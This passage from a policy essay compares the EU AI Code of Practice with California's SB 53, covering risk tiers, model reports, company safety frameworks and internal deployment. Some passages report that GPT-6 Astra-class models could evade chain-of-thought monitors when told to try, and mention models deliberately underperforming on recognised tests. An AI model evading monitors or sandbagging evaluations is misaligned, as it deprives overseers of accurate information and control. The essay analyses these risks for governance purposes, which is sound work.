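- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

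They also have to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights or public health. For these, they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

For example, a company might test its models on laboratory problems that a person would need to solve to make a biological weapon. It might decide that a model reaches its second tier if it solves 60 percent of them, and that it will release such a model only with strong filters on dangerous requests. A new model that solves 55 percent would not reach that tier.

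The model appears to fall short of the second tier, but the company must also apply a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the tests missed some of the model's abilities, that the model will improve later, or that users will get around its safeguards. If the company sets the margin at 10 percentage points, it treats the model as having reached the tier, and then has to add the filters and assess the risk again.

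#### The rule on proceeding

A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, both individually and together. It therefore cannot excuse a serious cyber risk on the grounds that the model is otherwise harmless.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before proceeding. It may have to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or withhold it from the market. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to withdraw or recall it. The company then repeats the assessment.

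#### Responsibilities within the company

Samwald and colleagues also specify how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk. The table shows an arrangement that the Code presumes is sufficient.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Oversees how the company manages systemic risk |
| **Ownership** | Executives who run research or products | Manage the risks from their models and the response to serious incidents |
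| **Support and monitoring** | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Helps with risk management, checks it and conducts risk assessments |
| **Assurance** | A head of internal audit or similar | Reports to the board or independent body on whether the company's measures are adequate |

The executive in charge of monitoring must not also be in charge of research or products. Otherwise the person who most wants to release a model could also judge its safety. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one board member.

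The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives indicators of this, such as letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against those who report risks to the authorities, but they are not separate requirements.

#### The yearly assessment

The company must assess its EU Framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model. It must do so earlier if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is failing to follow it, for instance after a serious incident or a major change in how it trains models.

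In the assessment, the company must consider whether the EU Framework suits its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also record any time it did not follow the Framework, explain why, and plan how to avoid future failures.

A company must send the AI Office its EU Framework and every update, without redactions, within five business days of approving them. Each update must list what changed and why. The requirement to send these documents does not cover the assessment itself, so a company that finds it broke its own rules could record the failure internally without sending the record to the AI Office, unless the office asked for it or the failure triggered another reporting duty.

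### What happens for each model

For each model, the company must carry out the process described in the EU Framework. During training, it runs quick tests at points it chose in advance. Before release, it must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

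The analysis includes tests of the model, but the company must also develop scenarios of how harm could occur and estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, a description such as "moderate", or a position on a grid of likelihood and impact.

The Code requires testers to try to draw out a model's full abilities at least as well as the attackers in the company's scenarios could, which may mean giving the model extra tools or training. Testers must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test. For most risks and methods, the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing.

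The company must also appoint independent external evaluators, unless it searches early and still cannot find qualified ones. In that case, it can still release the model, but it must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

#### The contents of a Model Report

The Model Report brings the results together for the AI Office. It includes:

- a description of the model, how people use it and how the company intends it to behave;
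- a detailed justification of why its systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
- the company's safety and security measures and how they meet their aims;
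- any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples let the AI Office judge a test for itself. If a company reports that its model failed to help with a dangerous task, the samples may show whether the model lacked the ability or refused. Five samples may be too few to tell, but the AI Office can ask for more.

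The report must also cover discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as a training method that makes it easier to spread a training run across many locations. The AI Office can therefore learn something about the company's research from a report on one model. However, the report covers only what is relevant to managing systemic risk, and it does not protect the research from theft.

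One report can cover several models if their assessments make sense only together. Smaller companies can provide less detail.

#### When the company must update the report

A company must update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Suppose a company justified releasing a model partly on the basis that its filters block nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, and stated that this justification would fail if there were a reliable way around the filters. If researchers later publish such a method, the company has to reassess the model and update the report.

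Other grounds for an update include a serious incident, a change in how people use the model, or a new testing method that shows the earlier tests were inaccurate. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for these updates. But if the company plans a change that requires an update, such as giving the model access to new tools, it has to finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change.

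The company must monitor the model after release to learn about such problems. It must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if the model is among the company's most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Because "most capable" is relative to the company's own models, even a company well behind the frontier has to provide updates on its best systemic-risk model.

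#### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

Companies often release smaller or cheaper versions of their best models, and repeating every test for each version could waste time. The Code therefore reduces some requirements for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model" and, for the risk in question, has to meet three conditions:

- it does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm;
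- the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

If the model meets these conditions, the company does not need external evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it meets them for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company does not need to make the six-monthly updates either. The company still has to write a Model Report, which must explain why the comparison is valid.

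Firm C's distilled model, from the examples in the previous section, could be a good candidate. The larger model it imitates can serve as the reference if the larger model has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report. If firm C had kept the larger model to itself and sent no report on it, the firm could not use it as the reference. Firm C might still be able to use another company's model, but only if it had enough information to assess that model fully, including access to its weights.

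A model released before 10 July 2025 can also be a reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This was a practical way to start the system, and models from that time are now far behind the frontier. But it is a weakness, because some comparisons may rest on a model that nobody has tested to the Code's standards.

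If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because researchers discover a serious danger, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The newer model can apparently stay on the market during that time, unless the discovery also shows that that model's own risks are unacceptable.

#### What the public can read

The AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions. The public may receive much less, because companies have to publish summaries of their EU Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies can remove commercially sensitive information from these summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards.

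The wording leaves companies considerable room to decide that publication is unnecessary. A company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publishing a summary would not make anybody safer. An outside researcher might reply that public test results help others find mistakes. The Code does not settle this disagreement, but it exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from publication, and it also exempts the EU Framework if all the company's models are in that category.

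### A worked timeline

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training its first systemic-risk model. On 1 March 2027 it learns that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and it plans to release the model in the EU on 1 June. The table shows the company's main deadlines, ignoring public holidays.

| Date | What the company must do | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| **15 March 2027** | Notify the Commission | Model-level, under the Act |
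| **12 April 2027** | Approve its EU Framework | Firm-level, under the Code |
| **19 April 2027** | Give the AI Office access to the EU Framework, if it approved it on 12 April | Firm-level, under the Code |
| **1 June 2027** | Finish the full risk assessment and provide the Model Report before or at release | Model-level, under the Code |
| **22 June 2027** | Provide the full Model Report, if the company qualifies for a delay | Model-level, under the Code |
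| **1 December 2027** | Provide an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | Model-level, under the Code |
| **1 June 2028** | Assess the EU Framework, if nothing has required this earlier | Firm-level, under the Code |

The company has to approve its EU Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Here the four-week limit comes first. If the company instead planned to release the model on 12 April, the two-week limit would come first and it would have to approve the Framework by 29 March.

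If the tests take 20 business days, they must begin by early May, well before the release. If the company also keeps a public call for external evaluators open for 20 business days, as the Code suggests, it should publish the call by early April. It would then be looking for evaluators while still finishing its EU Framework.

The company can delay the full Model Report by up to 15 business days, which moves the deadline to 22 June, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for accepting the risks, how the company decided to proceed, and any material changes to the wider risks, but it need not include the full test results. The delay applies only to the report, so the company must still complete the assessment before release.

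This order makes it harder for the company to choose acceptance criteria that the model will pass, because it has to set them by 12 April, probably before it has the final test results. It can still update the EU Framework in May. But if it raised a tier after seeing a worrying result, it would have to explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office could then see that the company had raised the tier shortly before release.

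The company will already have its EU Framework when it develops its next model, so the early deadlines will matter less and most of the new work will concern the model itself.

### Three weaknesses in the design

#### Companies choose their own acceptance criteria

The Code requires companies to set criteria but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, a company set its second tier for biological risk at 60 percent of the test problems. Another company could set the same tier at 80 percent. If both used a margin of 10 points and had a model that scored 65 percent, only the first would have to add strong filters, though each would have followed its own EU Framework.

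The second company would still have to justify its choice. The AI Office receives the EU Frameworks of all signatories, so it could compare the two companies' frameworks and ask why one company tolerates more risk. It could also conclude that the second company is failing to mitigate systemic risks as the Act requires, but neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure it could cite to support that conclusion.

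#### Release does not need approval

The company decides whether to release its model. It must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time of release, so the AI Office may receive hundreds of pages on the day the public starts using the model. If the company qualifies for the delay, full test results may arrive three weeks later.

The AI Office gets earlier warnings. In the timeline, it learns about the model 11 weeks before release and can read the EU Framework six weeks before, so it has time to ask questions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict or recall a model, but recalling one whose weights anyone can download would be largely ineffective because copies would remain in circulation.

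Requiring approval would also have drawbacks. The AI Office would need enough experts to examine every systemic-risk model quickly, and a slow review could keep useful models and security improvements from the public. These drawbacks are a reasonable argument against reviewing every minor update, but a weaker one against reviewing an openly downloadable model that is much more capable than any before it, because its release cannot be reversed.

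#### Some models are exempt from the security commitment

Signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. Each company sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues define such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Measures include encrypting the model's weights and restricting access to data centres.

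A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it when a better one is free. The exemption also spares companies the cost of guarding old models.

"Less capable" is ambiguous. A model could be worse than an open model at most tasks but better at designing viruses. If the company compared only overall ability, it might leave the model unprotected despite the greater biological danger. Under the Code, companies should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A careful company should therefore compare dangerous abilities separately, though the exemption does not explicitly require this.

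The exemption also makes a company's duties depend on what other developers release. If a developer anywhere in the world releases a very capable open model, signatories can stop applying the Code's security measures to their weaker models. Article 55 has no such exemption and still requires adequate cybersecurity for every systemic-risk model. The Code in effect treats very little protection as adequate for the exempt models, and the Commission could disagree in a particular case.

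Even when the commitment applies, the Code's detailed measures focus on protecting model weights. The same guards and network controls may also help protect a company's secret training methods, but the commitment only partly addresses the theft of algorithmic secrets, which Ball and Ramakrishnan see as a major reason for firm-level rules.

### The argument that the Code goes beyond earlier practice

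Leading AI companies had adopted some voluntary safety commitments before the Code was finished. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares these commitments and the companies' practices with the Code's third draft. A Code that only repeated what companies already did would have achieved little beyond a common format.

Its definitions suggest that it is meant to do more. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best methods at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". The EU Framework and the tests of each model must meet this higher standard. If all the leading companies became less careful, best practice would decline, but the state of the art might not.

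The Code also makes it harder for a company to abandon a safety policy quietly. A company can change a purely voluntary policy whenever it likes, but a signatory that changes its EU Framework must give the AI Office the new version and explain what changed. A signatory must also state in writing its reasons for releasing a model and the conditions that would prove those reasons wrong, and the Commission can later cite both against it.

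This is a good argument for the Code's reporting requirements, but a weaker defence of letting companies choose their own risk limits. Experts can often identify the most advanced way to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but research alone cannot settle how much help is acceptable, because that is partly a question of values. A company could use the best available tests and still choose a risk limit that most Europeans would reject. The drafters may have had little choice, because no agreed limit existed. If the AI Office compares the criteria it receives and publishes guidance on them, it could gradually narrow the differences between companies without waiting for a new law.

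## How California ties a published framework to reports on each model

SB 53 also combines a firm-level document with a model-level one, but it makes both compulsory and public. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" (here called the California framework). Each time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises how it applied the framework to that model. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework and publish only a basic report.

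### Ten topics and no risk limit

A California framework is a set of written protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and one framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. The California Legislature requires the developer to describe how it approaches ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
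3. applying safeguards in response to the test results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
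9. making sure that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

Because SB 53 requires a developer to describe only its "approaches", the developer has to explain how it sets its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. One company might treat a model as dangerous if it saves a trained biologist a few weeks of work on a weapon, while another might wait until a model can guide a novice through every step. Both would have covered the second topic. SB 53 does not specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before the risk is too high, which tests a developer must run, or what result would rule out a release. A signatory of the EU Code also chooses its own limits, but it may not proceed with a model until it has determined that the risks are acceptable. SB 53 has no such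 rule, so a California developer only has to follow whatever decision procedure it wrote down.

Under the first topic, a developer could name the national and international standards it consulted and explain that it found little in them to adopt. This is looser than what the Governor of California (2025) announced when he signed the law, which was that developers would have to describe how they have incorporated such standards, suggesting that they must incorporate some. The same item also covers "industry-consensus best practices", which are whatever the developers agree on.

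A framework must contain protocols and address all ten topics. Courts must also interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, so the attorney general could argue that a single vague sentence on each topic is not enough. Arguing that a clearly described threshold is too high would be much harder.

### Following the framework and changing it

A large frontier developer must publish its framework and comply with it. This makes the company's promises legally binding, which gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers usually ask an outside laboratory to test their safeguards before a release. The first has committed in its framework to do so every time, while the second has written that it may do so where appropriate. If both skip the test to meet a launch date, only the first has broken the law.

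The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The statute does not define "material" or set any test for the reasons, so a developer could justify dropping a safeguard by saying that its competitors do not use it.

The 30-day period also allows a developer to release a model under a changed framework before publishing the change. Suppose a developer abandons a commitment to outside testing on 1 March 2027 and releases a model without such testing two days later. It has until 31 March to publish the change, so people could be using the model for four weeks before they learn about it. A careful reader might notice sooner, because the transparency report has to describe the extent of third-party involvement. The statute does not specify which version of the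 framework binds the developer in the meantime. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, although the public might never see it.

### What a transparency report contains

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer, large or small, has to include seven items:

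- its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the types of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of these items concerns how dangerous the model is, so Firm A, whose revenue is too low to make it a large frontier developer, could publish a complete report without mentioning catastrophic risk. The list also leaves out training compute. If a company releases a powerful model without a transparency report, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company broke the law or the model fell below the threshold.

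Large frontier developers must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their framework;
- the results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- any other steps they took to fulfil the framework for this model.

The framework therefore affects what the report contains. If a company's framework provides for tests of biological and cyber risks but covers loss of control only in general terms, its transparency report can be equally general about loss of control. The third summary also does not require outside evaluators, because a company can answer "none".

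Developers can include the required information in a system card or model card, the technical reports that many companies already publish with a new model, instead of writing a separate document. The California Legislature encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

A developer can redact its framework or transparency report when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements are a useful safeguard against excessive redaction, but they probably do little about omissions. The four risk items are only summaries, and a developer that leaves an unfavorable test result out of a summary has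 not redacted anything. The law's ban on materially misleading statements could still apply if the omission makes the summary misleading.

### When a changed model needs a new report

Under the sixth topic, each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change to a model is big enough to require a new transparency report. The statute does not define "substantially modified", so the firm-level document largely determines when the model-level duty arises.

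Suppose two companies each give a released model more training, and each model's score on a test of hacking ability rises from 40 to 52 percent. The first company's framework defines a substantial modification as a rise of ten points or more on such a test. The second's defines it as a change that moves the model into a new risk tier, which begins at 60 percent. Only the first company has to publish a report, though both scores rose by the same amount.

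The second company could still lose in court. SB 53 itself imposes the reporting duty, so a judge might find that a model had changed substantially regardless of the definition in the company's framework. But someone would first have to learn about the change, and the missing report is the main document that would have revealed it. A company that later loosened its definition would probably have to publish the new wording and its reasons, because that revision would be hard to call immaterial.

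As Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out, a lasting definition of a new release is difficult to write, and developers know better than legislators which kinds of change affect their models' abilities. That is a reason to let developers write the definitions, and publishing them also lets outsiders compare them. Firm C, which distilled a smaller model from its largest one, would first check its own framework, which could state that distilled models count as modified versions of their teachers.

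Firm A has the same duty to report on substantially modified models. But small frontier developers do not write frameworks, so Firm A must interpret "substantially modified" for itself.

The law also requires the new report only when the model changes. If researchers discover a reliable way around an unchanged model's filters, the developer does not have to publish another transparency report, even if its original risk assessment relied on those filters. A signatory of the EU Code would have to update its Model Report in that case.

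### One company's framework and system card

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with both laws in mind, and it shows what these duties can look like in practice. The table compares the framework with the ten topics.

| Topic in SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
| **1. Standards** | Names ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, an international and an American standard, as influences |
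| **2. Thresholds** | Three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control |
| **3. Safeguards** | Measures matched to a model's capabilities and how OpenAI releases it; no release if the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels |
| **4. Review before release** | Tests against the tiers, then a written justification for accepting the risk |
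| **5. Third parties** | Outside experts and evaluators, partly to check OpenAI's own test results |
| **6. Updates** | A chapter on approving changes and assessing the framework |
| **7. Unreleased weights** | Encryption, continuous monitoring, access logs, and a rule that several people must approve access |
| **8. Incidents** | An internal plan for detecting, investigating and reporting them |
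| **9. Governance** | A chapter on who is responsible for managing risk |
| **10. Internal use** | The same risk process "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |

The document addresses every topic, in some places specifically. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical risks if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Because the comparison is with a fixed year, the tier does not become harder to reach as capable models become common. A model reaches the third tier if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

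Other parts leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. The tables describe what a model can do at each tier but do not list the safeguards each tier requires. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and it gives no figure for acceptable risk. But it commits to treating the best performance its testers can draw out of a model as a lower bound on the model's abilities, and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out.

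OpenAI's framework does not match the statute exactly. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people combines deaths and serious injuries, while OpenAI's wording gives a figure only for deaths. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. This may not matter much, because OpenAI also states that its framework covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them. The mismatch on the tenth topic is more significant. The statute covers all catastrophic risk from internal use and gives evasion of oversight as one example, but OpenAI's description of its framework's scope mentions only that example.

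In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card, a type of document that can serve as a transparency report. The seven basic items are simple facts that a developer can put anywhere in the card. The four risk summaries are harder to provide, and part of Astra's card shows how they relate to the framework.

OpenAI assessed, among other risks, whether Astra could evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This risk falls under loss of control, for which the framework has three tiers.

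OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had told them to try. It found no evidence that the model was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary text, so the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

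The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Readers would learn little from being told only that they were involved, because an evaluator who spent a week on biological risks would know nothing about Astra's ability to evade monitors.

OpenAI writes that it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating what it means for monitoring more capable models. Such research is easier to promise than a safeguard with a deadline.

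The framework describes a model in the second tier for loss of control as one that works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Astra's ability to evade monitors when instructed is evidence for part of that description, but it does not settle whether the evasion was reliable enough or worked against enough other methods. OpenAI makes that judgement, and outsiders can ask a precise question about it only because both the framework and the report on the model are published.

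Much of what developers publish about safety has little to do with catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. OpenAI's shorter overview of Astra's safety, for example, reports improvements in how the model handles requests for help with fraud and how it treats users under 18. These results are useful, but several are comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model can be safer than its predecessor and still pose an unacceptable risk.

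### How much companies commit themselves to

The documents written for SB 53 are still new, but companies were publishing voluntary frameworks before the law took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. The researchers adapted their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company had defined the maximum risk it would accept in each area, as a number or a described scenario.

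A company received 0 percent on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 50 percent for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". The table shows the results and a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion.

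| Area | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifying risks** | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| **Analysing and evaluating risks** | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| **Treating risks** | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| **Governance** | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The companies were better at describing how they would make a decision than what would make them decide against a release. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent on their procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score on safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent, because companies tended to describe research they hoped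 to do.

These low scores do not show that the companies manage risk badly. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark and looked only at frameworks, so a company with good internal practices but a short document would score poorly. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was wise. A company could therefore score well with a precise threshold that was far too high. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place, and three of them had helped design the benchmark. The researchers published their reasons for every score, which lets others check their judgements.

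The study is indirect evidence about SB 53. The researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its California framework because they considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive. A low score also would not mean that a framework is illegal. A company that wrote that it "may consider" pausing development in some circumstances would lose marks in the study, but it would have described its approach, as SB 53 requires. The study's ten topics do not include internal audit or a senior risk officer.

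The study gives more reason for optimism about California's rule on changes to frameworks. In August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them access to fuller versions of its publications. In September Google DeepMind replaced the names of the internal councils that oversaw its framework with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It had also defined one threshold for AI research partly by the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and it dropped that figure. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. Under California's rule, a large frontier developer could still make material changes like these to its framework, but it would have to publish its reasons.

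Under SB 53, breaking some voluntary commitments can also violate the law. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its draft framework to share its evaluation results. A large frontier developer that released a frontier model without a model card in 2026 would break the rule on transparency reports, regardless of what its own framework required.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy

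In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its California framework. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the document covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a separate, voluntary policy. It wrote that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve and competition intensifies.

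Two months later Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy. Version 3.0 removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. That commitment was already qualified, because the earlier version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. The new version also added commitments to regular Risk Reports, reviews by outside experts and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review*.

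SB 53's 30-day rule does not seem to have required Anthropic to explain this change. The rule applies to the California framework, and Anthropic had designated a different document as that framework, so the law would have required an explanation only if the company had also materially changed that document. Anthropic explained the change anyway, and Stelling and colleagues contrast its extensive public reasoning with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

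The result would have been much the same if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's California framework. The company would have had to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, and could then have followed that version. The law makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments without telling anyone, but still allows it to weaken them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use voluntary policies, separate from their California frameworks, for practices that go beyond the law. Breaking such a policy is not in itself a breach of the California framework, so a company can make its more ambitious promises in a document that the state cannot enforce. The company still may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, including statements about its voluntary policy, but it does not make a false statement by openly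 changing that policy.

This arrangement could also encourage openness. If every public promise became legally binding, companies might stop making promises they were not certain they could keep. A separate voluntary policy lets them try out new safety practices in public. Readers then need to know which document a pledge appears in, because breaking it may carry a penalty in only one of them.

### Disclosure in place of an outside standard

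Critics can argue from this that SB 53 lets companies judge themselves by their own standards, because no outside standard binds them. Competition could make this worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk partly by comparison with competitors. Meta, for example, set a threshold that a model reaches only if it would "uniquely" enable an attack. If one company releases a dangerous model, a second can argue that its own model adds little risk, so standards across the industry can fall without any company breaking its framework.

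Companies can answer part of this by pointing out that a developer that keeps to a fixed limit while its competitors ignore it may lose customers without making anybody safer. But this is a reason for a common limit for all developers, which SB 53 does not provide.

Defenders of SB 53 mainly argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. In the law's findings, the California Legislature describes a "robust and transparent evidence environment" as a way to protect consumers while drawing on the industry's expertise. A California State Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch", using transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Anthropic supports flexible rules because specific technical methods may soon be out of date. On this view, companies should first disclose what they do, and legislators can then require the best practices.

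The scoring study supports this defence. Its peer ceiling shows that a company could score three times the median using only provisions that other companies had already adopted, and the researchers could calculate this only because the frameworks were public. A legislator who wants to require a risk committee can now point to G42, which has one.

But the argument for waiting is stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. Methods for measuring and limiting the risks of frontier AI are immature, and even the peer ceiling for risk analysis was only 39 percent. It is reasonable to wait for evidence before writing detailed rules on these methods. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators, however, have used risk committees and internal audit for decades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies' weakness in governance may come from not adopting practices that already exist. California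 could have required some of these practices in 2025 without waiting to see what AI companies would disclose.

The disclosures may also be less useful as evidence than legislators hoped. The Legislature called for "standardized" reporting in its findings, but the law does not prescribe a format or a set of tests for the four risk summaries. If one company reports that its model solved 55 percent of a set of biology problems and another reports that its model gave experts "minor" help, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. A common template, or a short list of tests that every large developer had to run, would make the reports easier to compare without setting a limit on risk.

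SB 53 also does not make anyone responsible for turning the evidence into rules. The Department of Technology annually reviews the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but it does not have to read the frameworks or recommend changes to the ten topics. Legislators, academics and campaigners can choose to do this work, as the scoring study shows.

### Who reads the documents

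The EU and California also send their documents to different readers. The table compares what each government receives with what the public can see.

| Document | The government | The public |
|---|---|---|
| **EU Framework** | The AI Office receives the full text, without redactions | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| **Model Report** | The AI Office receives the full text, redacted only where national security law requires | A summary, on the same condition |
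| **California framework** | Reads the published version | The published version, with any redactions |
| **Transparency report** | Reads the published version | The published version, with any redactions |

The developer sends California confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but does not routinely give the state a fuller version of its framework or transparency report than the one it publishes. State officials therefore start with the same information about a released model as a journalist or a competitor. The developer must keep any redacted passages for five years, so they should still exist if an investigation begins.

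OpenAI uses the same document as its complete framework for California and as the public summary of its longer EU Framework, which the AI Office can read in full.

The difference is greater for individual models. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon and concludes that it cannot. In California, the company could publish a paragraph describing the test and the result. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office would also receive the detailed results and samples of the model's answers. Those samples might show that the model had refused to help rather than been unable to, which a reader of the Californian summary could not check.

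Thousands of researchers can look for mistakes in a published report, while the AI Office has limited staff and must keep much of what it learns confidential. Customers and investors can also put pressure on a company whose safeguards look weak, but only if they can read about those safeguards.

California's publication rule also benefits Europeans, since anyone can read a website, but only for companies that both laws cover. If Firm B, which has duties only in the EU, signed the Code and decided a public summary was unnecessary, the AI Office could be the only outside body to read its framework or its Model Report.

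## Models used inside the company before or without release

A company's Model Report or transparency report is usually due when it releases a model. Its staff may have used the model for months by then, and some models never reach the public. Most model-level duties do not apply before release, so outsiders depend largely on what the firm-level duties cover.

### Why release comes late

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release in 2023. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025; revised May 2026), a legal commentary, collects newer examples from developers' own reports. Anthropic gave its staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more staff used them over time. It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially" before release, and OpenAI used an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported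 that in February and March 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

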